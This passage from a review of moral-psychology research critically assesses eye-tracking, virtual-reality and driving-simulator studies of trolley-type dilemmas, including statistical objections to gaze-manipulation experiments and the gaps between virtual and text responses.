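The test of the peak has a less obvious weakness. The researchers picked the highest and lowest points of the average curve and then tested whether pupil size differed between them. Choosing the points this way makes a significant difference very likely, even if the curve mostly reflects noise. The peak is probably real, because the curves look alike across conditions, but the test adds little evidence for it.

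It is also unclear whether the peak has anything to do with morality. Skulmowski and colleagues cite earlier work by Einhäuser and colleagues showing that pupils widen around the time of a decision, apparently because of what follows the choice rather than the weighing before it. The pupil analysis left out the trials with empty tracks, which would have been a good comparison because students still had to steer left or right but nobody died. The peak could therefore reflect distress at killing someone or just the act of choosing a side.

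The researchers measured gaze before the key press by dividing the time each student spent looking at the victim's side of the screen by the time spent looking at the other side. A value above 1 means the student looked longer at the victim's side. The average over the three one-against-one dilemmas was 1.07, which was not significant (p = 0.089). The averages were 1.21 for gender, 1.03 for ethnicity and 1.07 for orientation. Only the gender result was significant (p = 0.044), and it would not have been after correcting for testing three dilemmas. The researchers couldn't calculate a value for the group dilemma because the ten people stood in the middle of the screen.

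Averaging ratios also tends to exaggerate such an effect. A student who looks twice as long at the victim's side scores 2, and one who looks half as long scores 0.5. Their average is 1.25, even though their preferences are equal and opposite. Scores in the gender dilemma varied widely (standard deviation 0.65), so the averaging could account for much of the apparent preference.

The measure is also crude, because a look anywhere on one half of the screen, even at empty track, counted as a look at the victim. The researchers chose areas this large because the figures moved across the screen as the trolley approached, and because students might search the surroundings for clues.

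Skulmowski and colleagues suggest that students may have looked longer at the victim to reassure themselves that their decision was right. A simpler explanation is that people generally look more at the option they are about to pick, and each choice in this experiment meant picking the track with the victim on it. Drivers also look where they are going to steer. Finding out whether the victim or the chosen track attracted the students' gaze would require letting them choose whom to save instead of where to drive.

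### Looking at victims in other trolley experiments

Later accounts have overstated this gaze result. Brouwer (2023), in *The time course of moral decision making*, reports that participants looked longer at the person they sacrificed "in order to reassure themselves", but doesn't mention that the effect was significant in only one dilemma or that the reassurance explanation was a guess.

Brouwer contrasts the study by Skulmowski and colleagues with an experiment R. M. Kastner published in 2010, using the switch and footbridge cases. Participants read each dilemma and decided what to do before seeing pictures of the people involved. Those who were willing to push the man off the footbridge looked at him less than at the workmen. They might have been avoiding him, but one man also offers less to look at than five. The two results don't contradict each other, because Kastner measured gaze after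 the decision and Skulmowski and colleagues measured it before.

Brouwer recorded both periods. The participants were 82 Dutch speakers who also knew English. Half heard the dilemmas in Dutch and half in English. After each story they saw two pictures, such as the man on the footbridge and the five workmen, for one second. They then heard a yes-or-no question about what they would do and answered by pressing a button. As in many earlier experiments, they gave more utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas in the foreign language (56%) than in their native one (46%).

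Following Skulmowski and colleagues, Brouwer expected people to look more at whomever they were about to sacrifice. Instead, they looked more at the picture with more people in it, whichever answer they later gave. This means that those who would push the man looked mostly at the people they were saving, while those who refused looked mostly at the people they were leaving to die. Participants might have looked at the larger group because they were concerned about outcomes, or because that picture had more in it to look at. They were also still listening to the question, and listeners tend to look at pictures of whatever they hear mentioned.

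After answering, participants who listened in Dutch looked less and less at the man, while those who listened in English showed no significant change. Brouwer suggests that people feel more guilt in their native language, but calls this explanation speculative. The experiment didn't measure guilt, and gaze alone can't show it.

### Effort and conflict in real donations

Researchers can also use gaze to estimate how much effort a decision takes. Rahal (2018), in *Cognitive processes in social and moral decision making*, reports a joint experiment with Leonard Hoeft and Susann Fiedler that did this. It used trolley-type dilemmas, including the crying baby, only to measure participants' moral preferences beforehand. Participants then made choices about real donations while an eye tracker recorded their gaze.

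A donation would pay for a cataract operation to restore the sight of a particular child. The 104 participants could leave it with that child or reallocate it so that two, three or four other children got the operation instead. Leaving it counted as deontological, because taking the operation away would break a commitment to the first child, and reallocating it counted as utilitarian. The researchers carried out one randomly selected participant's choice on one item, so each choice had a small chance of having real effects.

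Participants reallocated the donation 76% of the time, and those who had given more utilitarian answers to the trolley-type dilemmas did so more often. The screen showed who was due to receive the operation and what each option cost. Deontological participants spent a larger share of their time looking at the costs, even in trials where they left the donation with the first child. Rahal and colleagues had expected the opposite, that deontological participants would look mainly at who was due to receive the operation and utilitarian ones mainly at the costs.

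One interpretation is that people who refuse to take from one child still care what the others lose as a result. This agrees with Białek and De Neys's finding that people who refuse a useful sacrifice are less confident than people who refuse a pointless one. Another possibility is that people who always help the larger group don't need to study the losses.

The researchers used response time, the number of fixations and the number of items of information that participants looked at as signs of deliberation. If utilitarian choices require more deliberation, utilitarian participants should have scored higher on all three, but they did not. They looked at fewer items, and the participants with the strongest utilitarian preferences put in the least effort on every measure. The researchers take this as evidence that decisions are easy for people with strong preferences. By the same logic, strongly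 deontological participants should also have found the task easy, but the data on them are inconclusive. Only nine participants left the donation alone in more than 90% of trials, while 52 reallocated it that often.

These measures have the same weakness as response times, since a difficult choice takes more looks whether the person reaches it by intuition or deliberation. The results are evidence against the claim that utilitarian choices need more effort, but they can't show that utilitarian participants relied on intuition.

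The gaze cascade gave a more ambiguous result. Deontological participants at first looked equally at the two options, and shifted towards the one they would choose only near the end. Utilitarian participants favoured the option they would choose from the start. The researchers had predicted that deontological participants would show the steeper shift, as a sign of less conflict. Their shift was steeper, but because they started out undecided, which looks more like conflict than the absence of it. The result is therefore poor support for dual-process theory, even though it matched the prediction.

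After several similar trials, the utilitarian participants may have known what they wanted to do before the next one appeared, so their early preference need not reflect a quick moral reaction either. People's aims seem to guide where they look first in other tasks too. In the experiments described in *Visual saliency influences ethical blind spots and (dis)honesty*, people tended to look early at the option they would later report, even when reporting it was dishonest but profitable.

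### Does looking at an option make people choose it?

All the results so far are correlations, so they don't show whether looking at an option leads people to choose it or whether they look at it because they are already going to choose it. Finding out requires an intervention, and Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, intervened by controlling when people had to answer. Participants heard statements such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable", rather than trolley cases, and then saw two short answers, "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable".

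In the main experiment, a computer secretly picked one of the two answers at random as the target. Once the participant had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and the other answer for at least 250, the computer prompted them to choose. The 20 participants chose the target in 58% of these trials, and none of them noticed that their eye movements had triggered the prompt. In a further experiment, 21 people chose the target 55% of the time. The answer people looked at last predicted their choice better than the total time they had spent looking at each answer.

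The experiment doesn't quite support the researchers' conclusion that gaze influences moral decisions as well as reflecting them. If a person's preference wavers and their gaze merely follows it, interrupting them when they are looking at the target would catch them while they were leaning towards it. They would then choose it more often even if looking had no effect on their preference. *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface* compares the experiment to a diner who has given up veal, but whose eyes happen to be on the word "veal" when the waiter comes to take the order. If the waiter had come a second later, the diner might have ordered chicken. The waiter's timing affects the order, whether or not looking at the word made veal more tempting.

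Ben Newell and Mike Le Pelley raised a statistical objection in 2018, arguing that excluding some trials could have created the effect. If a participant didn't look at both answers for long enough within three seconds, the computer asked for a choice anyway, and the researchers left that trial out. This happened in 16% of trials in the main experiment.

For example, suppose someone prefers answer A and always chooses it, whatever the computer does. In 50 trials the target is A, and the person looks at it long enough every time. In the other 50 the target is B, and the person looks at it long enough in only 30. If the 20 failed trials are left out, the person chose the target in 50 of 80 trials, or 62.5%, even though the timing didn't affect any choices. With all the trials included, the figure is 50%.

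When Pärnamets and colleagues included every trial, the target's share fell from 58% to 54% in the main experiment and from 55% to 53% in the later one, though both results remained significant. But when Newell and Le Pelley ran the moral questions themselves, the effect disappeared once they included every trial. They found an effect on some perceptual judgements, and concluded that such subtle manipulations don't influence complex moral judgements.

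Falandays and Spivey (2020), in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, suspected that Newell and Le Pelley's participants already had firm opinions on many of the questions, which had been written for a different population. They reworded the questions and kept 36 on which students at their own university divided roughly evenly. When failed trials were excluded, 56 students chose the target 63% of the time. With all trials included, the figure was 52.3%, which was significant on a simple test but not on one that allows for differences between people and between questions (p = 0.087).

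The results for their unrelated yes-or-no questions, such as whether bacteria can live in boiling water, support the critics more strongly. Students chose the target 66% of the time with the failed trials excluded and 49% with them included. So the exclusions alone can produce a difference as large as the one the original experiment is known for.

Falandays and Spivey also simulated the experiment with a gaze-dependent drift-diffusion model, like the one Pärnamets and colleagues used in 2014. In each millisecond, the running total x for the answer a person is looking at changes like this:

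x(next) = x(now) + d × (A − θB) + noise

A is the value of the answer the person is looking at, B is the value of the other answer, and d sets the speed. θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the value of the answer the person isn't looking at. If θ is 1, gaze makes no difference. The simulation used θ = 0.5, so an answer's value was halved while the person looked at the other one.

With two equally good answers (A = B = 0.5) and d = 0.001, each millisecond of looking moves the total by 0.00025 towards the answer in view. After 750 milliseconds on the target and 250 on the other answer, the target leads by 0.125 on average. Given the noise in the simulation, that lead would result in the target being chosen about 65% of the time. The simulated rate was higher, at 80%, when failed trials were excluded, because gaze in the model also follows preference. With all trials included, it was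 58%.

This shows that a model of this type can produce the effect, but not that people work this way. The researchers say the simulation matches their data, including the disappearance of the effect for the yes-or-no questions. But for questions with a clear favourite, the model chose the target 55% of the time with all trials included, whereas the students chose it 49% of the time.

Ghaffari and Fiedler (2018), in *The Power of Attention*, tried to measure how much gaze itself contributes to choice. In their first study, with 116 people, they interrupted decisions in a similar way and again found more choices of the target, but they acknowledged that selection effects made the result hard to interpret. In the second, with 100 people, they showed the options one at a time, copying the order and timing from the gaze patterns of other people who had decided freely. A participant's own preference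 could therefore no longer determine where they looked.

The option shown last still had a small advantage. Ghaffari and Fiedler attribute at most 11% of the link between attention and choice to what people were made to look at, and the rest to preferences guiding attention. The manipulation changed only 1.19% of choices. This is the clearest evidence so far that gaze can affect moral choices but usually follows them, because the experiment avoids both problems with the interruption method.

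The effect may be larger when looking gives people information they would otherwise have missed. Civai, Capraro and Polonio studied people who could respond to an injustice by punishing the offender or compensating the victim. Participants tended to look up the information that suited their preference, such as the offender's payoff if they wanted to punish. When the researchers showed them the victim's payoff instead, they changed their behaviour. Under a tight deadline, people's choices may likewise depend on which victim they see first, because they have no time to look at the other. Researchers could test this in Skulmowski and colleagues' set-up by making one person visible slightly before the other.

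## Do people choose differently in virtual reality than on paper?

In the footbridge case, experiments usually find that more people push the man in virtual reality than say on paper that they would, and in some experiments the difference is over 50 percentage points. In the switch case, most people sacrifice the one person in either format, which leaves less room for a difference. Researchers have not yet established what causes the gap, and tests gave little support to the most popular explanation.

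In these experiments, participants see a computer-generated three-dimensional scene around them, usually through a headset that tracks their head movements. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, reviewed 26 experimental papers and three on method. They conclude that people tend to be more utilitarian in virtual reality than in text, though the size of the effect varies considerably. They didn't pool the results, so the review gives no average effect.

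### The switch case

Navarrete, McDonald and colleagues (2012), in *Virtual morality*, put 293 people beside a virtual railway switch. For one group, the trolley was heading for five people, and 90.5% pulled the lever to send it towards one. For the other group, it was heading for one person, with five on the other track, and 88.5% left the lever alone. These rates are close to those in surveys, but the experiment had no comparison group that read the dilemma as text.

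The second group's results also show how noisy such data are. The remaining 11.5% must have pulled the lever, steering the trolley away from one person and into five. Hardly any moral view supports that, so some of them probably acted out of curiosity, mischief or confusion. If so, a few people in the first group may have pulled the lever for the same reasons.

In a 2014 experiment by Patil and colleagues, forty people faced the same switch-type dilemmas in text and in virtual reality. They gave utilitarian responses 76% of the time in text and 95% in the simulation. The gap was larger among people who read the text first, while those who started with the simulation tended to stick to their choices when they later read the text. The cleanest comparison would use only the first format each person saw, because an earlier answer could not then influence a later one.

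Patil's participants used an ordinary monitor, not a headset, as Niforatos, Palma and colleagues (2020) mention in *Would you do it?*, so feeling inside the scene can't be essential to the effect. Niforatos and colleagues did use a headset and found a smaller gap. Thirty people decided five versions of the switch case on paper and in virtual reality, where they pulled the lever with a hand gesture. The person on the other track was a child, a woman, a man, a soldier or an injured man. Participants saved the five 76.7% of the time on paper and 82% in the headset. With 150 decisions in each format, the difference is eight decisions, which is weak support for the researchers' conclusion that virtual reality makes people more utilitarian.

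People who hear the dilemma described before the simulation begins might decide in advance, and the simulation would then only record that earlier decision. Richesin and colleagues tested this in 2022 by telling 60 people about the situation beforehand and leaving 59 others to work it out for themselves. In the informed group, 85% made the utilitarian choice, compared with 78% in the uninformed group, and the difference wasn't significant.

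### The footbridge case

In *Virtual Morality* (2016), Francis, Howard and colleagues built the first virtual-reality version of the footbridge dilemma. Twenty people put on a headset and stood behind a large man on a virtual footbridge. After half a minute, a voice told them that a train was coming. About 25 seconds later, a second voice told them that they could save the people in its path by pushing the man onto the tracks, that they should do it now if they were going to, and that it was their choice. They then had ten seconds to push him with a joystick. Another 20 people read the footbridge dilemma along with nine others. They had ten seconds to say whether pushing was morally acceptable and ten more to say whether they would do it.

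In the simulation, 70% pushed the man. Of those who read the dilemma, 20% called pushing acceptable and 10% said they would do it. Most of these participants were female psychology students, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 60 members of the public. This time 63% pushed in the simulation, while 10% of readers called pushing acceptable and 10% said they would do it.

The deadline can't explain this gap, because both groups had ten seconds to answer. If anything, the people on the virtual bridge were more hurried, because they heard about pushing just before their ten seconds began, while readers could take as long as they liked over the story. If hurried people fall back on refusing, as Greene's theory predicts, the simulation should have produced fewer pushes. The difference between judgement and choice can't explain it either, because readers were no more willing to say they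 would push than to call pushing acceptable.

Pushing a joystick feels little like pushing a person, so the Plymouth group added physical feedback. In the first experiment in *Simulating Moral Actions* (Francis, Terbeck and colleagues, 2017), 20 people read 15 dilemmas while holding the handle of a robotic arm. To harm the victim, they pushed the handle forwards into something that felt like a soft object, and to refuse, they pulled it back. They chose harm 54% of the time. Another 20 people, who answered with keys, said they would harm the victim 41% of the time and called it acceptable 33% of the time. The difference between 54% and 41% was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

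In the second experiment, participants wore a headset and could push a lifelike sculpture of a person. Pucci and Gagliardi report that 56% pushed, compared with 63% in the simulation without a sculpture. They say the physical feedback reinforced the utilitarian trend, but the share who pushed was slightly lower. With only 25 people, it's hard to conclude anything from the change except that feeling a body didn't bring the rate of pushing close to the level found in text.

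The same group found a similar gap in 2019, when 48 people faced the footbridge case in both formats after drinking alcohol or a placebo. Alcohol made no significant difference. Experience of emergencies doesn't seem to matter much either. *Virtual morality in the helping professions* (Francis, Gummerum and colleagues, 2017) compared 20 students with 20 trainee paramedics and 20 fire service commanders. The trainees and commanders made the same judgements and virtual choices as the students, but with less arousal and regret.

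Two further experiments compared the formats. Terbeck and colleagues tested 107 people in 2021. Maćkiewicz and two colleagues tested 82 in 2023, replacing the large man on the bridge with a woman. The table shows the experiments that used both formats. Where readers answered two questions, it gives the share who said they would act.

| Experiment | People | Case | Utilitarian, simulation | Utilitarian, text |
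|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues, 2014 | 40 | switch-type | 95% | 76% |
| Niforatos and colleagues, 2020 | 30 | switch-type | 82% | 77% |
| Francis and colleagues, 2016, students | 40 | footbridge | 70% | 10% |
| Francis and colleagues, 2016, public | 60 | footbridge | 63% | 10% |
| Francis and colleagues, 2019, all drinks | 48 | footbridge | 71% | 13% |
| Terbeck and colleagues, 2021 | 107 | footbridge | 43% | 31% |
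| Maćkiewicz and colleagues, 2023, pushing | 82 | footbridge | 53% | 18% |

All the differences are in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain them all. But the gap in the footbridge case ranges from 12 to 60 points, and the smallest gap comes from the largest experiment. If Terbeck and colleagues' two groups were about equal in size, a gap of 12 points could easily be due to chance.

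A larger study, *Killing for the greater good* by McDonald, Defever and Navarrete (2017), had 222 American students face both the switch and footbridge cases in a headset, but it had no text group. To push the man, students had to reach out an arm. In the switch case 93% made the utilitarian choice, compared with 52% in the footbridge case. The researchers contrast the 52% with a survey in which 12% called pushing permissible, but 51% of the Moral Machine website visitors studied by Awad and colleagues chose to push. The gap between headset and survey responses is therefore 40 points or almost nothing, depending on the survey, so only experiments that draw both groups from the same pool are much use for measuring it.

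The students' results show that much of the difference between throwing the switch and pushing a man off a bridge remains in virtual reality. A small experiment with people who used their own headsets at home also found this difference, as all participants threw the switch and 60% pushed the man. About half of people still don't push him in a simulation.

### Do vivid outcomes explain the gap?

Patil and colleagues proposed an explanation based on Cushman's action-outcome account, and Francis and colleagues adopted it for the footbridge case. Readers have to imagine the five deaths, but people in a simulation can see who will die if they do nothing. This gives the outcome more weight, and for some people it outweighs their aversion to the act. Greene's theory seems to predict no such shift, because a frightening, lifelike scene should strengthen the emotional reaction against pushing, or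 at least not weaken it.

The explanation fits Cushman's account less well than it appears to. A simulation makes everything more vivid, including the man within arm's reach and the push that kills him. In Cushman's account, people learn to dislike types of action, so carrying out a push ought to trigger the aversion at least as strongly as reading about one. For the explanation to work, the simulation would have to make the five more vivid without doing the same for the one, and Cushman's account includes no reason why it would.

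The reasons people give afterwards are also ambiguous. In *Physical presence during moral action in immersive virtual reality*, Terbeck and colleagues asked participants to explain their choices. Those who had read the dilemma more often mentioned abstract principles or consequences for themselves, such as breaking the law, while those who had worn the headset more often mentioned the people in the dilemma. The researchers' example of the latter, not wanting to hurt "that particular person", is a reason for refusing to push, so the finding doesn't clearly support the explanation that virtual reality makes outcomes more vivid.

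Maćkiewicz and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the simulation. Pucci and Gagliardi describe two predictions. If vivid deaths make people push, fewer people should push when the deaths are less visible. If an aversion to the act of pushing holds people back, more people should act when a gesture replaces the push, because they have never hurt anyone that way.

The results didn't fit either prediction well. In virtual reality, with the deaths less visible, 53% (20 of 38 people) still sacrificed the woman by pushing and 55% (21 of 38) by gesturing, compared with 18% and 27% of readers. In a second experiment, with 36 people, the researchers made the deaths easier to see and hear. This didn't significantly change the choices, and 64% made the sacrifice whether by pushing or gesturing.

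Experiments this small could miss a moderate effect, and people who face both movements may repeat their first choice to be consistent. Unlike throwing a switch, a gesture that sends a woman to her death is still an act directed at her, so it may not reduce the aversion much. The results don't refute Cushman's theory of moral judgement, but they make it hard to believe that visible deaths account for a gap of 30 points or more. People who used the robotic arm saw only text and were still somewhat more willing to do harm than people who answered with keys, which is further evidence against that idea.

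A second dilemma used by Niforatos and colleagues suggests that virtual reality can strengthen motives other than concern for outcomes. Thirty people decided how to interrogate a bomber whose hidden bombs were about to go off. When he was plotting another attack, people in virtual reality chose physical torture much more often, and psychological tactics less often, than people on paper. The researchers interpret this as a desire for retribution.

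### What else differs between the formats?

One difference was in the instructions. The text version of the footbridge case states both that the stranger will die and that the five will be saved, while the voice on the virtual bridge mentioned only saving people. Francis and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that participants could see what would happen to the man. They may be right, but a character in the scene also suggested the push and told participants to hurry up if they meant to do it, which put more social pressure on them than a written question does.

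The virtual reality participants had also practised pushing before they faced the dilemma. In Francis and colleagues' experiment, they had to push a virtual object when they heard a tone. In McDonald and colleagues' experiment, they pushed barrels off the platform and watched the barrels stop a railcar. People who read the dilemma had no comparable practice. This training may have taught the virtual reality participants that pushing was expected, and so made them more likely to push in the dilemma.

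McDonald and colleagues raise a related worry. People come to a laboratory to take part in something, so when the only options are to act or to stand there, they may assume that the experimenter wants them to act. A version in which pushing the man saves nobody, like the congruent dilemmas of process dissociation, could measure this. McDonald and colleagues included one, with the five people on a safe track, but they excluded everyone who killed unnecessarily and did not report how many there were.

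The order of the cases probably explains little. McDonald and colleagues originally presented the switch case first, but they suspected that people then pushed to be consistent, so they reversed the order after 37 participants. They report only the combined rate, 115 pushes out of 222. Even if all 37 early participants pushed, 78 of the other 185 (42%) must also have pushed.

Francis and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Readers who answered with a joystick gave about the same responses as those who used keys, and experience with video games didn't predict pushing. The workmen's cries for help don't explain the pushing either, since most people who pushed did so before the shouting started.

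In the second experiment, the people in the simulation scored much higher on psychopathic traits than the readers did, although the researchers had assigned everyone at random. A difference that large should arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments, so something may have gone wrong with the assignment. The difference in traits probably doesn't explain the gap in choices, because the scores didn't predict who pushed, and the first experiment found the same gap between groups with similar scores.

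Nobody gets hurt in either format, but this may matter more in a simulation. A reader can imagine a real man, whereas a person in a headset sees a computer-generated figure and knows what it is. McDonald and colleagues consider whether people care less about digitised victims, and answer that simulations arouse people more than text does.

In Francis and colleagues' first experiment, heart rates rose by about five beats a minute during the virtual dilemma and fell during the practice task. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems that people responded to the victims as if they were real. The practice task had no approaching train, screaming or collision, and the second heart-rate reading came after the crash. A vivid scene can raise heart rates by itself, as horror films do even though viewers don't believe that the actors are dying. I think vividness is the hardest alternative explanation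 to exclude, because every way of making the victims look more real also changes how vivid the scene is.

### Arousal and attention

If emotion makes people refuse to sacrifice anyone, the most aroused participants should be the least willing to do it. Navarrete and colleagues found this in the switch case, measuring arousal by skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. Patil and colleagues reported the opposite, that higher arousal accompanied more utilitarian choices.

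The two findings may not conflict. As Francis and colleagues describe it, Patil's result compares formats: the simulation was more arousing than the text and produced more utilitarian choices. Navarrete's result compares people who all faced a simulation. A simulation could arouse everyone and make sacrifices more common for some unrelated reason, while the most upset participants still refrained from making them.

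Later experiments don't settle whether people choose differently in virtual reality. Heart rate did not predict choices in either of Francis and colleagues' experiments, even though the measurement included the reaction to the crash. Sterna's *You can't judge me!* found that higher arousal just before a decision was associated with more utilitarian choices in personal dilemmas but not in impersonal ones. The result for personal dilemmas is the reverse of what Greene's theory suggests.

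McDonald and colleagues have the best evidence that emotion holds people back from pushing the man. Among those who pushed him, arousal was high before the push and dropped afterwards, and there was no such drop when people threw the switch. But those who pushed were almost as aroused overall as those who refused (0.12 against 0.15 on a standardised scale, where individual scores typically varied by more than 0.2). The test of whether arousal explained the difference between the push and switch cases was not significant.

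Only one of these experiments, by Liu, Dai and Cao in 2025, interfered with deliberation. It had 60 people answer switch and footbridge dilemmas while doing an easy or a demanding mental task. Utilitarian responses fell from 33% with the easy task to 20% with the demanding one, as Greene would predict. They were also twice as common in virtual reality (36%) as in text (18%).

The effect of the task is larger than the meta-analysis of such studies would suggest, since the average effect there was close to zero, and it is the opposite of what Zheng and colleagues found with dot patterns. The rate of utilitarian responses to impersonal dilemmas was also strangely low, at 36%, while the headset experiments on the switch case described above found around 80% or more. The study is small, and small studies on this question have often disagreed, so the result is uncertain until someone repeats the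 experiment.

### How realistic should a simulation be?

Erick Ramirez, as summarised by Pucci and Gagliardi, argues that the simulations are too crude to show how people behave. Participants suddenly find themselves on a bridge or beside a switch with no explanation of why they are there. In Patil and colleagues' version, they floated above the railway and went through eight dilemmas in quick succession, while the surviving figures stood motionless among the dead. Ramirez thinks people who notice this artificiality adjust their moral expectations, much as they would in a video game.

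Ramirez and Scott LaBarge also object to solving this problem by making simulations more realistic. They argue that if it would be wrong to put someone through an experience in reality, it is also wrong to do so in a simulation that feels real. Together, the two objections leave very little room for this kind of research, since a simulation realistic enough to tell us much would be unethical to build.

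The principle seems too strong as it stands, since it would apparently rule out a realistic flight simulator in which trainee pilots can crash. But the worry behind it has some merit. The footbridge case makes participants treat a person's body as a tool and may leave them with a disturbing memory. Someone who pushes the man may also go home believing they are the sort of person who would kill for the greater good, when a voice in their ear and a few minutes of practice with barrels could have strongly influenced their choice.

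## What do people do when they have seconds to steer a car?

When people in a driving simulator have about one second rather than four to choose a victim, they choose less consistently, but there is little sign that their priorities change. When people choose for a self-driving car instead of steering, haste may make them favour pedestrians over passengers, but the evidence for this is weaker.

Like Foot's tram driver, most drivers in these experiments will hit somebody whatever they do, so their choices mainly show whom they would rather spare.

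### Two obstacles and an arrow key

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017), Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car. Most were students or visitors to a philosophy conference. They wore a headset and drove along a foggy suburban road until two obstacles appeared, one in each lane. They couldn't brake, but they could change lanes with the arrow keys until about 15 metres before impact. Just before the collision, the scene froze and the screen went black.

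The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, single people and groups, and in some trials one lane was empty. Each person had four seconds to respond in nine trials and one second in nine others. A rising tone showed how much time they had left.

The researchers used trials with an empty lane to count mistakes, since hardly anyone would deliberately hit an obstacle with a free lane beside it. Drivers hit the obstacle in 2.8% of these trials when they had four seconds and in 12.0% when they had one. Steering at random would have produced 50%. Hurried drivers also changed lanes more often, 1.04 times per trial compared with 0.82, so the extra mistakes don't seem to come from freezing.

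### One number for each victim

Sütfeld and colleagues then tested how well three statistical models could predict which obstacle a driver would spare. The pairing model has a separate number for each of the 153 possible pairs, so it can represent circular preferences. With four seconds to choose, for example, it ranked the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer and the deer above the goat. The obstacle model gives each obstacle a single value, which rules out circular preferences. The cluster model has only five values, one each for an empty lane, objects, animals, people and groups. All three models also allow for any preference for the left or right lane and for the lane the car started in.

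The researchers fitted each model to nine tenths of the choices and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on every choice.

| Model | Numbers to estimate | Correct predictions, 4 s | Correct predictions, 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| Cluster | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

The pairing model did worst because it had too little data. Each condition had 909 choices, or about six per pair, so many of the model's estimates reflected chance. The obstacle and cluster models predicted about equally well, and the researchers preferred the cluster model because it is simpler.

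The obstacle model is a value-of-life model. If A and B are the values of two potential victims, and lane preferences are left aside, the probability that a driver spares the first is

P(spare A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A − B)))

In the model, a driver spares the more valued victim 88% of the time if the two victims' values differ by 2, and 73% of the time if they differ by 1. If the values are equal, the driver spares each victim half the time. When drivers had four seconds to choose, the model's value was 2.76 for a boy and 2.12 for a man. The difference is 0.64, so the model predicts that drivers would spare the boy 65% of the time.

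These models' accuracy of over 90% is less impressive than it seems. The cluster model predicted 91% of choices even though it treats any one person as equal to any other, so most of the pairs must have been easy, such as a person against an object. The researchers also excluded three participants because more than half of their choices contradicted the model, which will have raised its accuracy slightly.

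The results also don't show that drivers ignore age or sex, because the experiment included few direct comparisons between people. In the slow condition, a man and a woman appeared together in only five trials. Drivers hit the man in four of them (80%), whereas the obstacle model predicted 42%.

### Noisier choices or different values?

Time pressure could make drivers follow their preferences less reliably, or it could change the preferences themselves, for instance by making drivers ignore a victim's age.

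The model can separate these effects. Suppose a child has a value of 3, an adult 1 and a dog −1. The third column of the table shows what happens if noise halves all the differences between these values. The fourth shows what happens if the only effect of haste is that people stop valuing the child more than the adult.

| Choice | Unhurried | More noise | Age ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child spared over adult | 88% | 73% | 50% |
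| Adult spared over dog | 88% | 73% | 88% |
| Child spared over dog | 98% | 88% | 88% |

Noise weakens every preference in proportion and leaves the ranking intact. A change in values weakens some preferences more than others, or reverses them.

In Sütfeld and colleagues' experiment, the range of values in the fast condition was half that in the slow one, and the two sets of values differed significantly (p = 0.037). The narrower range looks like an effect of noise in the drivers' choices, and simple slips could produce much of it. If a driver presses the wrong key 12% of the time, no preference can show up in more than 88% of choices, so even the strongest preference will look like a difference in value of about 2.

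By a rough estimate, haste would have to reverse about one choice in ten to raise the error rate from 2.8% to 12%. Those reversals alone would lower the obstacle model's accuracy from 92% to about 84%. It actually fell to 81%, so slips explain most of the drop. Misidentified victims could explain the rest, since recognising a figure as a child takes longer than noticing that a lane is empty.

The researchers say they can't tell whether hurried decisions were really less clear-cut or whether drivers just made more mistakes. Either way, the choices became less consistent, which the researchers take as an argument for leaving such decisions to algorithms.

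*How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) reports a second experiment, which gives better evidence on this question because all the victims were human. In it, 93 people, mostly undergraduates, chose between two victims of different ages and sexes. They wore a headset throughout, which showed a realistic road in some trials and only words and simple symbols in others. They had about four seconds to choose in the slow trials and 1.2 or 1.6 seconds in the fast ones.

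Across all conditions, participants spared children about 90% of the time, women about 60% and old people about 10%. The next table gives the estimated strength of these preferences and how much time pressure changed them. The units are log-odds, the same scale as the differences in the value-of-life model.

| Feature of the victim | Effect on being spared | Change under time pressure |
|---|---|---|
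| Young | +8.1 | −3.0 |
| Old | −6.9 | +2.5 |
| Female | +2.6 | −1.0 |

All three preferences shrank by roughly a third, as we would expect if time pressure only made choices more random. If hurried people had stopped caring about age but still cared about sex, the two age preferences would have shrunk much more than the preference for women. The data give no reason to assume that people's values changed, but the estimates are imprecise, and the change in the preference for women was inconclusive by itself, so a modest change in values could have gone unnoticed.

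The researchers couldn't tell from this result where the noise came from. Participants may have pressed the wrong key or mistaken an old man for a younger one. They may also have decided before they finished weighing the two victims, which would have the same effect on their choices. The drift-diffusion model represents such early decisions as a lower threshold.

Pucci and Gagliardi's summary of this experiment, that time pressure reduced utilitarianism, is misleading because neither answer in a one-against-one dilemma saves more lives. Saving the person with more years left to live could be called utilitarian, but the preference for saving women weakened by a similar proportion, so the effect wasn't specific to utilitarian choices.

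### Staying in lane, on screen and in a headset

Both experiments also measured whether drivers preferred to stay in their starting lane, which is the closest thing to a preference for inaction in a moving car. In the 2017 experiment, Sütfeld and colleagues found this preference only when drivers had four seconds. It was weak, shifting an even choice to about 62% against 38%, and it mattered only when the two obstacles had similar values. Its direction is also slightly uncertain, because with the coding given in the article, the negative coefficient would mean that drivers tended to leave their lane.

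People with more time were more reluctant to intervene, which is the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts if staying in lane counts as the deontological response. The 2019 article provides little support for this pattern. It found a clear but small preference for inaction in its first experiment, and the evidence for that preference was inconclusive in its second. Time pressure didn't appear to change the preference. Sütfeld and colleagues also doubt that people steering a car see staying in lane as refraining from harm.

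The first of the 2019 experiments compared a headset with an ordinary monitor, using 85 people. Each person answered 20 dilemmas with a realistic picture of the road and 20 in words and symbols. The researchers found no conclusive difference in choices between headset and monitor, or between pictures and words. In the second experiment, however, participants valued old people more when they were shown as figures on a road than when they were described in words. This may be because the word "elderly" draws attention to age, or because the old figures looked younger than intended. Some participants said they needed longer to tell the old figures from other adults.

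People in the headset had about four seconds to choose, while people at the monitor had unlimited time, so any effect of the headset could have cancelled an effect of the deadline. This probably didn't happen, because 72% to 82% of the untimed answers also came within the headset group's time limit. Four seconds seems to be enough for most people to make this sort of choice.

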